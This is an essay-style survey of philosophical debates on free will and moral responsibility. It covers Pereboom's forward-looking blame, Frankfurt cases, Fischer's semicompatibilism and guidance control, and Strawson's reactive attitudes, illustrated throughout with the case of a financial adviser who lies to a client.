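In his 2021 book *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions*, Pereboom describes blame as moral protest, which he defines as "a stance of opposition to an agent" for having acted immorally or for being disposed to (quoted in Pamela Hieronymi's review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*). The protester typically wants to change the wrongdoer's dispositions, but may have a larger goal, such as social justice. Pereboom also adds a fourth aim to his original three, restoring the victims' integrity.

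The additions help with wrongdoers who will not listen. Suppose the adviser laughs at the client's questions. The client has little hope of reforming him or repairing their relationship, but she can still warn other people and insist publicly that he wronged her, so that nobody thinks she was just careless with her money. Pereboom's models are Gandhi and Martin Luther King. Menges notes in *How Not to Defend Moral Blame* that Gary Watson had already described both men in 1987 as confronting their oppressors without objectionable blame.

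The new account also changes what it means to forgive. Philosophers often describe forgiveness as overcoming resentment, which a consistent skeptic would not feel. Pereboom suggests that the client forgives the adviser when she gives up her stance of protest against him.

### Scanlon and Bok on answerability

Pereboom regards his account as a version of the answerability that T. M. Scanlon and Hilary Bok each defended in 1998. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on skepticism, they hold that people are open to demands to justify their actions and attitudes because these are connected to their capacity for evaluative judgement. The adviser judged that his bonus mattered more than his client's savings, so she can ask him to defend that judgement. Pereboom accepts this condition and adds that the demand is worth making because of what it can achieve.

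Whether Scanlon and Bok can accept the addition depends on the rest of their theories. Scanlon thinks the client blames the adviser when she judges that his attitudes have damaged their relationship and revises her own attitudes accordingly, for instance by no longer trusting him. Scanlon considers her response appropriate because of what the lie shows about the adviser, even if blaming him does no good. He agrees with Pereboom that a wrongdoer's suffering is not good in itself, but he gives a different reason for blaming.

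Bok is closer to Pereboom. She starts from the position of someone deciding what to do, who has reason to ask whether their past conduct met their own standards so that they can do better. But Bok is a compatibilist and offers this as an account of moral responsibility itself, whereas Pereboom offers his as an account of what is left of it once we give up basic desert.

### Taking charge

Bruce Waller, as firm a skeptic as Pereboom, thinks that moral responsibility would require "the godlike power of making ourselves from scratch", which nobody has. But he also thinks that people have take-charge responsibility for their own lives, which they value and enjoy exercising. Someone who takes charge of organising a conference agrees to invite the speakers, book the rooms and do whatever else it needs. Whether they deserve blame if the conference fails is a separate question.

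Saul Smilansky objects that people who take responsibility for something become morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry replies with the example of a conference that fails because of a snowstorm. The organiser took charge, but few people would blame her. Skeptics say she doesn't deserve blame even if it fails because she was lazy, since her laziness also comes from factors outside her control. The snowstorm example shows that taking charge is not enough to make someone blameworthy, but the reply works for the lazy organiser only if the general arguments for skepticism do. Someone who rejects those arguments will say that she deserves blame because she took the job on and then neglected it.

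Waller still believes in free will. He understands it as a natural capacity to explore alternatives and control one's behaviour, which other animals share to some degree. He keeps free will and gives up moral responsibility, which reverses Fischer's priorities. He could say that the adviser lied of his own free will and can take charge of becoming more honest, but does not deserve blame. Pereboom agrees about the blame but defines free will differently, so he would say that the adviser lacked it.

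Waller has also asked why people find moral responsibility so hard to give up. Lake describes people's commitment to it as the main subject of Waller's book *The Stubborn System of Moral Responsibility*, in a paper of the same title that introduces a symposium on the book.

### Without alternatives, are there obligations?

When the client tells the adviser that he ought not to have lied, she seems to imply that he could have told the truth. Philosophers call the principle behind this "ought implies can". If determinism means that he could not have told the truth, he seems to have had no obligation to tell it, and it is unclear what she is blaming him for.

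Pereboom accepts much of this. He finds it plausible that determinism would rule out moral obligation, and he thinks obligation depends on alternatives in a way that basic desert does not. To save forward-looking blame, he distinguishes two uses of "ought". We use the first to demand a particular action from a particular person, which implies that the person can do it. We use the second to say what would be good, as when we say that someone who has had a run of bad luck ought to win the lottery. His example is a husband who cannot control his abusive behaviour. It may be unfair to say, in the first sense, that he ought to have behaved differently. But it ought to be the case that he is not abusive, and we can recommend that he stop if this might help him become able and willing to. The client can recommend honesty to the adviser in the same way.

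She also wants to say that the lie was wrong. Ishtiyaque Haji argues that an action is wrong if and only if the agent has an obligation not to do it, so without obligations nothing is wrong. Pereboom agrees that whatever we have an obligation not to do is wrong, but he doubts the converse. If a psychopath could not have avoided deceiving someone, it is doubtful that he had an obligation not to, but the deception was still wrong.

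Pereboom proposes ranking a person's options by the value of their consequences. An option is wrong if it ranks so low that someone suitably placed would be morally justified in protesting against actions of that type, partly for the sake of protection, reconciliation and moral formation. Because the test concerns types of action, a lie can be wrong even if protesting against that particular lie would be useless. But Pereboom acknowledges that, on this definition, an action's wrongness cannot explain why protest is appropriate, whereas most people would say that the client may protest because the adviser wronged her.

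Nelkin thinks the loss of obligation is a larger problem than Pereboom suggests. Pereboom discusses it as a consequence of determinism, but he also objects to event-causal libertarians that indeterminism alone gives people no additional control. If the "can" in "ought implies can" refers to control, indeterminism alone will not restore obligation either. People may then lack obligations unless they are agent causes, which Pereboom thinks they probably are not. His distinction between the two uses of "ought" still works, but he needs it whether or not determinism is true.

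She also asks how he can appeal to rights. The client's right to protect herself seems to imply that other people have a duty not to stop her, and if nobody has duties, it is unclear what the right consists of. Nelkin similarly doubts that two people would be friends if neither had any more obligation to help the other than to help a stranger, though they might like each other and wish each other well.

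Pereboom tries to replace obligation with something that serves nearly the same purpose. He understands a friend's commitment to help in times of need as a recommendation that the friend makes to himself and resolves to honour. If the friend seems likely to break it, the person in need can appropriately protest, because of the good that protest does. This account fits most of what happens between friends. But a friend can abandon his own resolution, and then only the other's protest would hold him to it, whereas an obligation would still bind him after he changed his mind.

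Pereboom's treatment of rights also has a drawback. He counts violations of rights as bad consequences, so it could be better to violate one right to prevent several other violations. Nelkin borrows an analogy from Philippa Foot: if morality required us to make sure there was no shouting, we might achieve this by shouting. Pereboom accepts that his view is revisionary here, but thinks it would seldom conflict with ordinary judgements in practice.

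Morris (2023), in *Is Morality Open to the Free Will Skeptic?*, accuses skeptics of a double standard. Pereboom has warned against revising the concept of free will so radically that it becomes a different concept, yet he redefines "wrong" in terms of justified protest. Morris argues that ordinary moral judgements involve desert just as ordinary beliefs about free will do, so if skeptics may revise the concept of wrongness, compatibilists and revisionists may revise the concept of free will. Pereboom's best defence is the example of the psychopath, since people can call the psychopath's deception wrong without thinking that the psychopath deserves to suffer. This suggests that "wrong" can lose its connection with desert and keep much of its meaning. The defence is weaker for "ought", since Pereboom admits that we may have to give up one ordinary sense of the word.

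Skeptics could instead deny that "ought" implies "can". Two groups of experimenters found that ordinary people ascribe obligations even to those who cannot fulfil them. Morris thinks their questions were ambiguous, and reports that the results of one of these experiments reversed when Miklos Kurthy and colleagues used clearer questions. Participants then mostly followed the principle, at least when the person they were judging had not caused their own inability.

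### Promises, consent and paternalism

Coates (2018), in *Hard incompatibilism and the participant attitude*, argues that hard incompatibilists cannot make sense of the obligation to keep a promise, the significance of consent, or the claim that paternalism is wrong unless something outweighs its wrongness. He concludes that they would have to revise our relationships radically.

A version of Professor Plum's story shows why promises are a problem. Suppose the neuroscientists press their button and Plum promises White his house. Most people would probably say the promise does not bind him. If nothing relevant separates this case from an ordinary promise in a deterministic world, ordinary promises do not bind anyone there either. The problem remains even though morality can make heavy demands on people who have agreed to nothing, because people who make promises create the demand on themselves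 by an act of will.

A skeptic can reply that we have good reasons to enforce ordinary promises, because people need to rely on one another, and good reasons not to enforce promises that someone has induced by tampering with a brain. These reasons are about the effects of the practice, so they cannot show that Plum basically deserves anything, but they can show which promises we should treat as binding. The reply works fairly well for the adviser's promise to repay his client, but less well for a promise made in private to someone who has since died, which many people think still binds.

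Skeptics can appeal to consent as well as effects. Vilhauer (2024), in *Free Will Denial, Punishment, and Original Position Deliberation*, defends a social contract theory for people who deny free will and moral responsibility. He thinks criminal justice is fair to those it targets if people would consent to it on the assumption that they would be among the targets. A similar test might support rules about promising and paternalism. However, imagined consent cannot replace real consent. A patient's refusal of an operation matters even if she would have agreed to it under ideal conditions.

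Consent and paternalism are easier for the skeptic to explain than promises. The client's consent to the investment was defective because the adviser had deceived her, and the difference between informed and deceived consent does not depend on whether she was the ultimate source of her choice. Now suppose the firm paternalistically locked away her remaining savings for her own good. Coates requires only that this be a wrong that something else could outweigh, and Pereboom can accept that it is by counting the interference with her liberty as a bad consequence. If Waller is right that people value taking charge of their own lives, that also helps explain why the interference is bad.

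### Responsibility or management?

A critic might accept all this and still deny that Pereboom has described responsibility. If the client speaks to the adviser in order to change him, she may seem to be managing him, as a trainer manages a dog. P. F. Strawson raised a related worry about treating people merely as objects of policy.

Pereboom can point out that she gives the adviser reasons and leaves him to assess them. A pill that made him honest overnight would protect her just as well, but it would not reconcile them, because he would not have acknowledged what he did to her. The way he is changed therefore matters to at least one of Pereboom's aims, reconciliation.

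Hieronymi supports the objection with a different example. She imagines a chauvinist who thinks that promoting women at the same rate as men means lowering standards, and who could not bear to see things differently. She resents him, although she does not believe that he could avoid thinking this way. She is not trying to train or punish him, and she would go on resenting him even if she decided that a protest would do harm. She compares this with parents' pride in their teenage children, which may build the children's self-esteem but is not felt for that purpose. In her view, by resenting him she is simply registering his disrespect and the threat it poses. Pereboom also argues that anger tends to make things worse. Hieronymi replies that the people who respond badly to anger might be the ones who should change.

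If she is right, someone can respond to a wrong without claiming that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer and without trying to achieve anything. Skeptics could accept this kind of resentment, because it involves no claim about basic desert. It would also give them a response that Pereboom's account leaves out, one that is appropriate simply because of what the person did.

The omission shows up in the case of a second adviser who has never lied but certainly would for a large enough bonus. Pereboom's aims of protection and moral formation apply to this adviser almost as much as to the first, and his definition of protest covers people who are merely disposed to act badly. Only the first adviser has a victim to compensate and a relationship to repair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we hold people responsible when we respond to them in ways that judging them responsible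 makes appropriate. So the parts of Pereboom's account about reconciliation and the victim most resemble responsibility. If protection and moral formation were his only aims, it would be fair to call his account management.

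## Semicompatibilism and responsibility without the ability to do otherwise

Pereboom gives up basic desert and keeps other kinds of responsibility. John Martin Fischer thinks determinism gives us no reason to do this, because responsibility never required the freedom that determinism seems to take away. In *Precis of My Way* (2010), he defines semicompatibilism as the view that determinism is compatible with moral responsibility, "quite apart from whether causal determinism rules out regulative control", his term for the freedom to choose and do otherwise.

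Semicompatibilists claim only that people could be responsible for what they do even if determinism removed the freedom to do otherwise. They need not think that determinism is true or that it would remove this freedom. Fischer, who does not deny free will, calls the view "officially agnostic" on that second question, though he finds the arguments that determinism would remove the freedom very plausible.

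Fischer wants a theory of responsibility that does not depend on physics. Suppose physicists who thought the basic laws involved probabilities of 99 percent discovered that the true figure was 100. It would be odd if a client then had to stop blaming an adviser who lied to her. Discovering that the figure was below 100 after all should make no difference either. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (2006), Fischer calls this broader view, which allows for responsibility in both cases, supercompatibilism. He admits that this is a reason to want such a theory, not evidence that one is true.

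### Why the freedom to do otherwise is in doubt

Van Inwagen's Consequence Argument is the main reason to think that determinism removes the freedom to do otherwise. Applied to the adviser, the version that Cyr gives in *Is Semicompatibilism Unstable?* runs:

1. If determinism is true, the state of the world in the remote past and the laws of nature together entail that the adviser lies.
2. So if he was free to tell the truth, he was able either to make the remote past different or to break a law of nature.
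3. Nobody is able to do either.
4. So if determinism is true, he was not free to tell the truth.

Some compatibilists reject step 2 because they think he could have been free to tell the truth without any power to change the past or the laws.

In van Inwagen's formal version, most of the controversy concerns a rule he calls beta. If nobody has a choice about one fact, and nobody has a choice about whether a second fact follows from it, the rule implies that nobody has a choice about the second fact. According to *How to Make Beta Better*, van Inwagen had to revise what he meant by having no choice because Thomas McKay and David Johnson had found a counterexample. Suppose someone could toss a coin but doesn't. Nobody could have made sure that it landed heads, so nobody has a choice about its not landing heads, and the same goes for tails. Van Inwagen's rules then imply that nobody has a choice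 about its landing neither heads nor tails, but the person who could have tossed it does have a choice about that. Several philosophers have since repaired the argument, for example in *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism*.

Fischer argued in an early paper, *van Inwagen on Free Will*, that the argument was not decisive. But he thinks it draws on deeply ingrained common-sense beliefs that the past and the laws of nature are fixed, and he prefers a theory of responsibility that would still hold if the argument is sound.

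### Jones and Black

Incompatibilists usually infer the loss of responsibility from the loss of this freedom by using the principle of alternate possibilities: a person is morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Hardly anyone questioned the principle before Frankfurt attacked it in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969).

Frankfurt began with a case in which Jones has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts out of terror, he is not responsible for the action. But suppose he acts for his original reasons, though the threat would have made him act if he had not already decided to. He then seems as responsible as he would be without the threat. So a threat seems to excuse people because it is the reason they act, not simply because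 it leaves them no alternative.

One could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty. Frankfurt therefore introduced Black, who wants Jones to act in a certain way but would rather not intervene unless he has to. In Fischer's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), Black is a neurosurgeon who has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. It monitors Jones as he decides how to vote. If he shows an inclination to choose the Democrat, the device will make him choose and vote for the Republican. Jones chooses the Republican for his own reasons, so the device does not intervene.

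Jones could not have voted for the Democrat, but he did just what he would have done if Black had never existed, so it seems unreasonable to give him less credit or blame. Usually, whatever makes an action unavoidable also brings it about, as a compulsion does. Black makes Jones's vote unavoidable without bringing it about, and Frankfurt concludes that the principle is false.

If he is right, it still does not follow that responsibility is compatible with determinism. Black's device never intervenes, whereas in a deterministic world the past and the laws of nature actually lead to the decision. Pereboom argues on this ground that determinism rules out responsibility, and Fischer recognised in 1982 that such an objection was possible. Fischer has since looked for some feature of deterministic causes, other than the removal of alternatives, that would undermine responsibility, and thinks there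 isn't one.

He also compares determinism with divine foreknowledge, a comparison that *Some Speculations about Semicompatibilism* (Griffith, 2017) discusses. If God has always known that the adviser would lie, God's belief guarantees the lie without causing it. Some philosophers would hold the adviser responsible in that case, but not if earlier causes guaranteed the lie. Fischer asks why it should matter so much whether what guarantees the lie also causes it. Pereboom would answer with the case of Professor Plum.

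### Does Jones really lack alternatives?

Jones did have one alternative, since he could have shown the inclination that would set off the device. Fischer calls such possibilities flickers of freedom and thinks they are too slight to matter. He imagines someone who is not responsible for an action because he has no alternatives. Fischer thinks no fair-minded person would say that this man becomes responsible if we add that he might have blushed involuntarily and so triggered a device like Black's. William Rowe complained that Fischer had just stipulated which alternatives count. Fischer replies that he is offering considerations, not a proof, and that philosophers seldom have more to offer on such a disputed question.

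Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet have each pressed a more serious objection, which is a dilemma. The device must rely on some sign of what Jones is about to decide. If the sign guarantees his decision, an earlier cause determined it, and a libertarian will not agree that he is responsible. If it does not, he could have shown the same sign and then chosen the Democrat anyway, so he had a real alternative.

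Frankfurt touched on the matter in a footnote, where he imagined that Jones's face always twitches before one kind of decision and never before the other. He pointed out that the twitch itself need not be determined. This is little help, because the dilemma concerns the connection between the twitch and the decision.

Fischer is willing to suppose that the sign determines Jones's decision. He argues that if Jones isn't responsible, the reason cannot be that Black's idle device closes off Jones's alternatives. This argument doesn't require the libertarian to agree at the outset that Jones is responsible. But a libertarian can answer that whatever determined the decision had already closed off those alternatives.

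Pereboom's reply is stronger because it allows the decision to be undetermined. In his example, Joe is tempted to claim an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only if a strong moral reason occurred to him, which might happen at any moment, and even then he might still cheat. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that will make him cheat if such a reason occurs to him. None does, and he cheats on his own. Nothing determined his decision, yet he could not have decided to be honest, because the device would have acted first. At most, a moral reason could have occurred to him. Joe could be blamed for not thinking harder only if its occurring to him were under his control.

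Alfred Mele and David Robb offer an example without the sign. A process in Jones's brain will produce the decision at a certain moment unless he makes the same decision on his own at that moment. Critics reply that a brain with only one open path is hard to distinguish from a deterministic one.

Even some compatibilists dislike this strategy. In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, Kadri Vihvelin argues that stories like Frankfurt's should not change the mind of anyone who starts out believing the principle. Fischer thinks there are reasons to reject the principle that do not involve Black. For example, Luther reportedly said that he could do no other, and people admire him for it. Defenders of the principle answer that Luther formed his conscience through earlier choices, when he did have alternatives. The principle may survive all these examples, but its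 defenders now have to argue for it, and Joe's case is hard for them to answer.

### Guidance control

Jones seems to have some control over his vote, even though he could not have voted differently. Fischer illustrates this kind of control with a car. A driver who turns right in an ordinary car could have turned left instead, so she has regulative control. Now suppose the steering has a hidden fault that would have made the car go right in just the same way if she had tried to go anywhere else. She never tries, so the fault has no effect, and she guides the car to the right as usual. She would not be guiding it if a sneeze had made her jerk the wheel. Fischer calls this kind of control guidance control, and thinks responsibility requires no other kind. The car only illustrates the distinction, because the driver could still have tried to turn left, whereas in Frankfurt's example Black would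 prevent Jones from even deciding to vote differently.

In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Mark Ravizza define guidance control more exactly. An agent has guidance control over an action if and only if the action comes from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. They use "mechanism" to mean just the way an action comes about, such as ordinary deliberation. They hold this mechanism fixed and ask how it would respond to different reasons, so they can test Jones's deliberation while ignoring Black's device.

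Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the two parts of moderate reasons-responsiveness:

- The mechanism must be regularly receptive to reasons. There must be possible situations in which there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same mechanism operates, and the agent recognises the reason. These situations must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral ones.
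- The mechanism must be at least weakly reactive to reasons. There must be at least one such situation in which the agent not only recognises the reason but does otherwise because of it. This reason need not be moral.

To show why a pattern is needed, they describe someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. If she would recognize that $5 million was too high a price but not that $6 million was too high, her grasp of reasons would be too erratic for her to be responsible.

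The other situations only help to describe the mechanism that actually operates. The agent need not be able to bring them about, so the account does not require the freedom to do otherwise. Similarly, a glass is fragile even if nothing will ever knock it off its shelf, and it would be just as fragile in a deterministic world.

Hypnosis or a secret device could produce reasoning that responds to reasons in these ways, so responsibility also requires that the mechanism be the agent's own. In his reply about Plum, which Pereboom discusses, Fischer says that people make the mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. This means seeing, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that they are fair targets of the reactive attitudes.

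The adviser who lied for a bonus meets all these conditions. He knew that lying to a client is wrong, and he would have seen a large enough fine as a reason not to do it. If the call had been recorded, he would have kept quiet. He has long seen himself as someone others can fairly blame for how he treats them. All this could be true in a deterministic world, so on Fischer's theory he is responsible whether or not he could have told the truth.

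A kleptomaniac with a literally irresistible urge is not responsible. She may see that stealing is wrong and that a guard is watching, so she is receptive to reasons. But if she would steal in every situation in which the urge operates, she is not even weakly reactive. The adviser may have had no more alternatives than she has, but Fischer can still treat them differently because only the adviser's reasoning would have responded to different reasons.

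### Gaps in responsiveness

Few compulsions are absolute. Mele describes an agoraphobe, Fred, who has not left his house for ten years but would leave if it were on fire. That is enough for weak reactivity, so Fred counts as responsible for staying indoors. Fischer and Ravizza require only one such situation because they think reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise can react to all of them. Fred's case makes this hard to believe, because fleeing a fire does not show that he could go out to buy milk.

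Fischer says he could drop this claim and require responsiveness to a wider range of reasons. McKenna suggests strengthening the reactivity condition enough to handle such cases while keeping it weaker than the receptivity condition, though he repeats Mele's warning that it is hard to say how much weaker. A stronger requirement would not damage semicompatibilism, which never depended on responsiveness to a single reason being enough. It would leave the border between weakness and compulsion vague, but any theory that excuses compulsion has that difficulty.

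One could defend the original claim by saying that a fire would make Fred act from panic, which is a different mechanism. The verdict on Fred would then depend on how we count mechanisms, and there is no agreed way to do that. Ginet proposes asking instead whether the agent, as he actually was, would have responded to other reasons. Fischer likes the idea but suspects that "the agent as he actually was" will be just as hard to define.

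Todd and Tognazzini raise a similar problem about recognising reasons. Tony slaps someone to amuse a friend. He can see that anyone else's pain is a reason not to slap them, but he cannot see this about his victim. He seems to meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, yet it is unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise. Fischer and Ravizza might reply that Tony's blind spot is too strange to fit an understandable pattern. But then he would not be responsible for slapping someone else either, even if he knew that their pain counted against it. The best revision Todd and Tognazzini consider is to require that the agent can recognise the reason that actually counts against the action. The adviser easily meets this requirement, since he knew he was deceiving his client.

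Mele's example of Phil raises a problem for the ownership condition. Phil is a normal adult, except that the philosopher Ted Honderich has persuaded him that he is not a fair target of the reactive attitudes. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, he has therefore not taken responsibility, so he isn't responsible for anything he does. People could then escape blame by becoming convinced skeptics. Fischer is willing to drop the requirement that people see themselves as fair targets, as long as they see, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world.

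That would deal with Phil's case, but it would make the ownership requirement even less able to rule out manipulation. Steward (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and the Irrelevance of Physics*, already finds the requirement too weak, because a manipulator could implant the required beliefs along with the reasoning. She thinks a compatibilist would do better to accept that responsiveness to reasons is enough for responsibility, even in a manipulated person.

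### Steward on the power to refrain

Steward is an incompatibilist, but she agrees with Fischer that it would be absurd to let physicists decide whether anyone is responsible. She denies that determinism is a question for physicists. It would be one only if the basic physical laws, perhaps together with chance, governed everything else, including wars, stock market crashes and people's decisions. She rejects this view, and thinks that free agents evidently exist, which is a good reason to believe that determinism is false.

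Steward also thinks that Fischer has overlooked the most important reason for requiring alternatives. Philosophers usually require them because it seems unfair to blame people who could not have done otherwise, and she grants that small alternatives are useless for that purpose. A heroin addict may be able to wait two seconds or inject the other arm, but this hardly makes it fair to blame her. Steward's own reason is that a movement is an action only if the agent had the power to refrain from that particular action. She thinks Jones has this power in spite of Black, because anything Black's device produced would have been a different event, and arguably not Jones's action. If determinism were true, on her view, Jones would lack this power, and his vote would be something that merely happened in him.

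Fischer's complaint about flickers does not answer this argument, because Steward claims only that Jones would not be doing anything without the power to refrain, not that this power makes him blameworthy. But if she is right and determinism is true, no person or animal has ever done anything. She thinks even a cow that cannot help grazing in a lush field settles for herself where to start and which side of her mouth to chew with.

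Many people will find it more obvious that the adviser acted when he lied than that every action requires a power to refrain. Steward can agree that he obviously acted and conclude that determinism is false, but this conclusion depends on her claim that action requires such a power. Her main support for that claim is that a deterministic world seems to leave no place for an agent to intervene. Compatibilists reply that agents are among the causes in such a world and do not need to intervene from outside.

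### Maier's charge of instability

John Maier, in a 2015 paper that Cyr discusses, objects that semicompatibilists separate powers that belong together. Suppose Rachel speaks Mandarin but is numbed by novocaine. She has the general ability to speak it but does not now have the option. Maier defines the general ability to do something as having the option of doing it in a suitable proportion of similar circumstances. Skills and potentialities depend on options in a similar way. Maier therefore thinks it is unstable to say that determinism might deprive people of options yet leave them with the more general powers on which Fischer bases responsibility.

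Cyr answers that "option" is ambiguous. If an option is anything that can happen to or through a person, whatever people do is an option for them, even if determinism is true. If an option is something that a person has the power to bring about, Maier's charge also requires the assumption that anyone who has one option has another. Semicompatibilists reject this assumption. They can say that Jones had the power to vote for the Republican, and used it, although he could not have done anything else. Cyr suggests guidance control as an account of this power, and defines general abilities, skills and potentialities in terms of it, just as Maier does. Determinism may then rule out some options without ruling out all of them.

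This answers the charge of instability, but it makes general abilities look odd. If the Consequence Argument is sound, the only option people have in a deterministic world is to do what they actually do. The adviser's general ability to tell the truth would then depend on how often he tells it in similar circumstances, and a habitual liar might lack the ability. Cyr could count only circumstances in which the liar wants to be honest, but his account would then be close to the older compatibilist analysis of "could have done otherwise", which has difficulty with compulsion. Fischer can avoid these problems because his test concerns how someone's deliberation responds to reasons, not what options they have.

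### Is guidance control free will?

Fischer's use of "free will" varies with the context. In 2006 he wrote that responsibility does not presuppose free will "in the sense of genuine access" to alternative possibilities, which leaves room for other senses. In the same paper he described nonhuman animals as lacking free will. In *Precis of My Way* he equates "acting freely" with "exhibiting guidance control" and calls this the relevant kind of free will. So he is willing to call guidance control a kind of free will, provided this doesn't imply that people could have done otherwise.

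Fischer admits that people without regulative control could not make a difference to the world in the sense of choosing among futures that are really open. He thinks the value of acting freely lies instead in making a statement. A person who acts freely adds to the story of her life, much as an artist expresses herself in a work, and she can do this without alternatives. Those who want free will in order to make such a difference will feel that he has left out the important part.

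Whether semicompatibilists should call guidance control "free will" depends on the definition. Guidance control does not qualify if free will is the ability either to act or to refrain, but it does if free will is whatever control responsibility requires and Fischer's theory is correct. Fischer's judgement about the adviser is the same under both definitions.

Pereboom defines free will more narrowly, as the control that basic desert requires. Fischer does not commit himself to a single concept of responsibility. He allows that being responsible might mean being an appropriate target of the reactive attitudes, being open to moral judgement, or being someone whom others can ask to explain their behaviour, and he thinks guidance control is the right condition for any of these. Guidance control counts as free will in Pereboom's sense only if people who have it can also deserve blame in the basic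 sense.

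## Responsibility grounded in social practice and its effects

Fischer finds the adviser responsible because of how the adviser's deliberation works. Other philosophers start with how the people around him resent, forgive, reward and punish one another. They ask what these responses require and what they achieve. On their accounts, the adviser is responsible if he is the kind of agent who can properly be treated in these ways, and he can be that kind of agent without libertarian free will.

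### P. F. Strawson on what people demand of each other

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson tried to reconcile optimists and pessimists about determinism. Optimists hold that punishment and moral condemnation would still be justified if determinism were true, because they influence behaviour in desirable ways. Pessimists reply that condemnation is justified only if people really deserve it, which requires a freedom that determinism rules out. Strawson said he did not know what the thesis of determinism was. He thought the optimists had left out something vital, but that the pessimists were wrong to look for it in metaphysics.

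The optimists had left out how much people mind about each other's attitudes. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. People demand a certain amount of goodwill from one another, and for Strawson, to make this demand is to be prone to resentment and indignation when others disregard it. An agent is responsible if the demand properly applies to him. Excuses show that he met it after all, while exemptions, such as childhood or severe mental illness, show that it does not fully apply to him.

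Strawson calls the alternative the objective attitude, which means seeing someone as a case for treatment, training or management. It can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude, forgiveness or the love that two adults feel for each other. You can fight or negotiate with a person you see this way, but you cannot quarrel or reason with him. People take this attitude towards the severely deranged. They can also take it for a while towards normal adults, to escape the strains of a relationship, to help with policy, or out of curiosity.

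Strawson then asks whether accepting determinism could give anyone reason to take the objective attitude towards everyone. Determinism does not imply that all wrongdoers have excuses, since a world where people caused harm only by accident or for an acceptable reason would result from universal goodwill, not from determinism. Determinism also cannot imply that everyone is abnormal. The only remaining possibility is that people who accepted determinism would always see normal adults as they now see the deranged. Strawson finds this practically inconceivable, because people are too deeply committed to ordinary relationships for a theory to change that.

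He adds that when people adopt the objective attitude, it is never because they think someone's behaviour is determined. A psychoanalyst suspends ordinary moral reactions to a neurotic patient while helping the patient to act from conscious purposes, in the hope that the suspension will become unnecessary. If the analyst suspended these reactions because the patient's behaviour was determined, a cure would give no reason to resume them, since in a deterministic world the cured patient's behaviour is determined too.

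One could still ask whether it would be rational to give up the reactive attitudes if determinism were true. Strawson replies that they belong to the framework of human life, and that people can justify or criticise particular responses only within that framework. He compares them to the habit of expecting the future to resemble the past, which people can refine but not give up. Even if people could choose whether to keep these attitudes, he thinks it would be rational to decide by weighing what human life would gain and lose, and the truth of determinism would have no bearing on that. On his account, the client's resentment is justified because the adviser knew he was lying, was under no duress and is capable of ordinary relationships.

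A pessimist could challenge the step about abnormality. Strawson says that people take the objective attitude towards the deranged because the deranged are incapacitated for ordinary relationships, and an incapacity, unlike an abnormality, could affect everyone. The pessimist might say that determinism deprives everyone of a capacity that responsibility requires, such as the ability to do otherwise. Strawson can answer that he means incapacities such as living in a world of delusion, which most people plainly do not have. But he would then need to show that no other incapacity matters.

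Strawson's claim about the framework is harder to assess. McKenna and Russell, in *Perspectives on P.F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment"*, quote a later book in which he says that our disposition to these attitudes is "naturally secured" against arguments that they are unjustified in principle. But resentment can be unfair even if people cannot stop feeling it. Some skeptics also argue from within the practice. Pereboom's argument about Professor Plum starts from our ordinary reluctance to blame someone whom neuroscientists have manipulated, and extends it to other people. Strawson allows a lot of criticism of that kind, so he cannot dismiss the argument as a demand for justification from outside.

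People also probably do not have to choose between resentment and human isolation. Strawson's examples of involved reactions include hurt feelings, which Pereboom would keep. Strawson argues that resentment, indignation and guilt have common roots and "stand or lapse together", but this does not show that hurt feelings or love would disappear with them.

### Schlick and Smart on influencing conduct

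Strawson never denied that blame is useful. He says in the last paragraph of his lecture that the optimist's view is right if we modify it radically, by remembering that moral practices express people's attitudes as well as regulating their behaviour. McGeer (2014) even calls the position she finds in the lecture "avowedly consequentialist".

Moritz Schlick, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, had defended the unmodified view in 1930. He thought the whole problem of free will came from confusing two kinds of law, as Bonicalzi (2024) explains in *Free Will: A Pseudo-Problem?* A state uses laws to tell people what to do and threatens those who would rather do something else, whereas laws of nature only describe what happens. The laws of astronomy do not force the planets to move as they do, and a psychological law that describes how people choose does not force them to choose that way. For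 Schlick, the freedom that responsibility requires is freedom from compulsion.

To ask who is responsible for an act is, in his view, to ask whom to punish. He regards punishment as educative because it gives the offender a motive not to repeat the act and other people a motive not to copy it. The responsible person is therefore the one whose motives the punishment needs to influence. The great-grandparents who passed on their vices to the offender may be among the causes of the act, but punishment cannot influence them. If someone acts under threat, the person making the threat is responsible, because that is the person whose behaviour society needs to change. People with severe mental illness are excused because promises and threats would not change what they do.

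The adviser lied for a bonus. A fine would give him, and others in his position, a reason to be honest that might outweigh the next bonus, so Schlick would count him as responsible.

Bennett (2008), in *Accountability (II)*, credits theories of this type with explaining why only some causes of an action excuse the agent, which is difficult to explain. If determinism is true, a brain tumour that makes a man commit murder and the ordinary brain of a greedy adviser are both sufficient causes of what their owners do, yet only the tumour excuses. On Schlick's theory, this is because threats might have deterred the adviser but not the man with the tumour. Bennett thinks this puts the boundary of responsibility in about the right place, but for the wrong reason.

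Campbell (1951), in *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?*, a libertarian's reply to Schlick, offers several cases in which the boundary seems to be in the wrong place as well:

- Punishing a dog that steals its master's chops may well improve its behaviour, but nobody thinks the dog morally responsible.
- People hold the dead responsible for present troubles, although no punishment can reach them.
- People blame an offender less if he had a terrible upbringing, although there is no reason to think that he is any harder to influence than other offenders.
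- A sincere but muddled man may pursue a dangerous course at great cost to himself because he believes it is his duty. Society may need to deter him, but it would be wrong to call him wicked.

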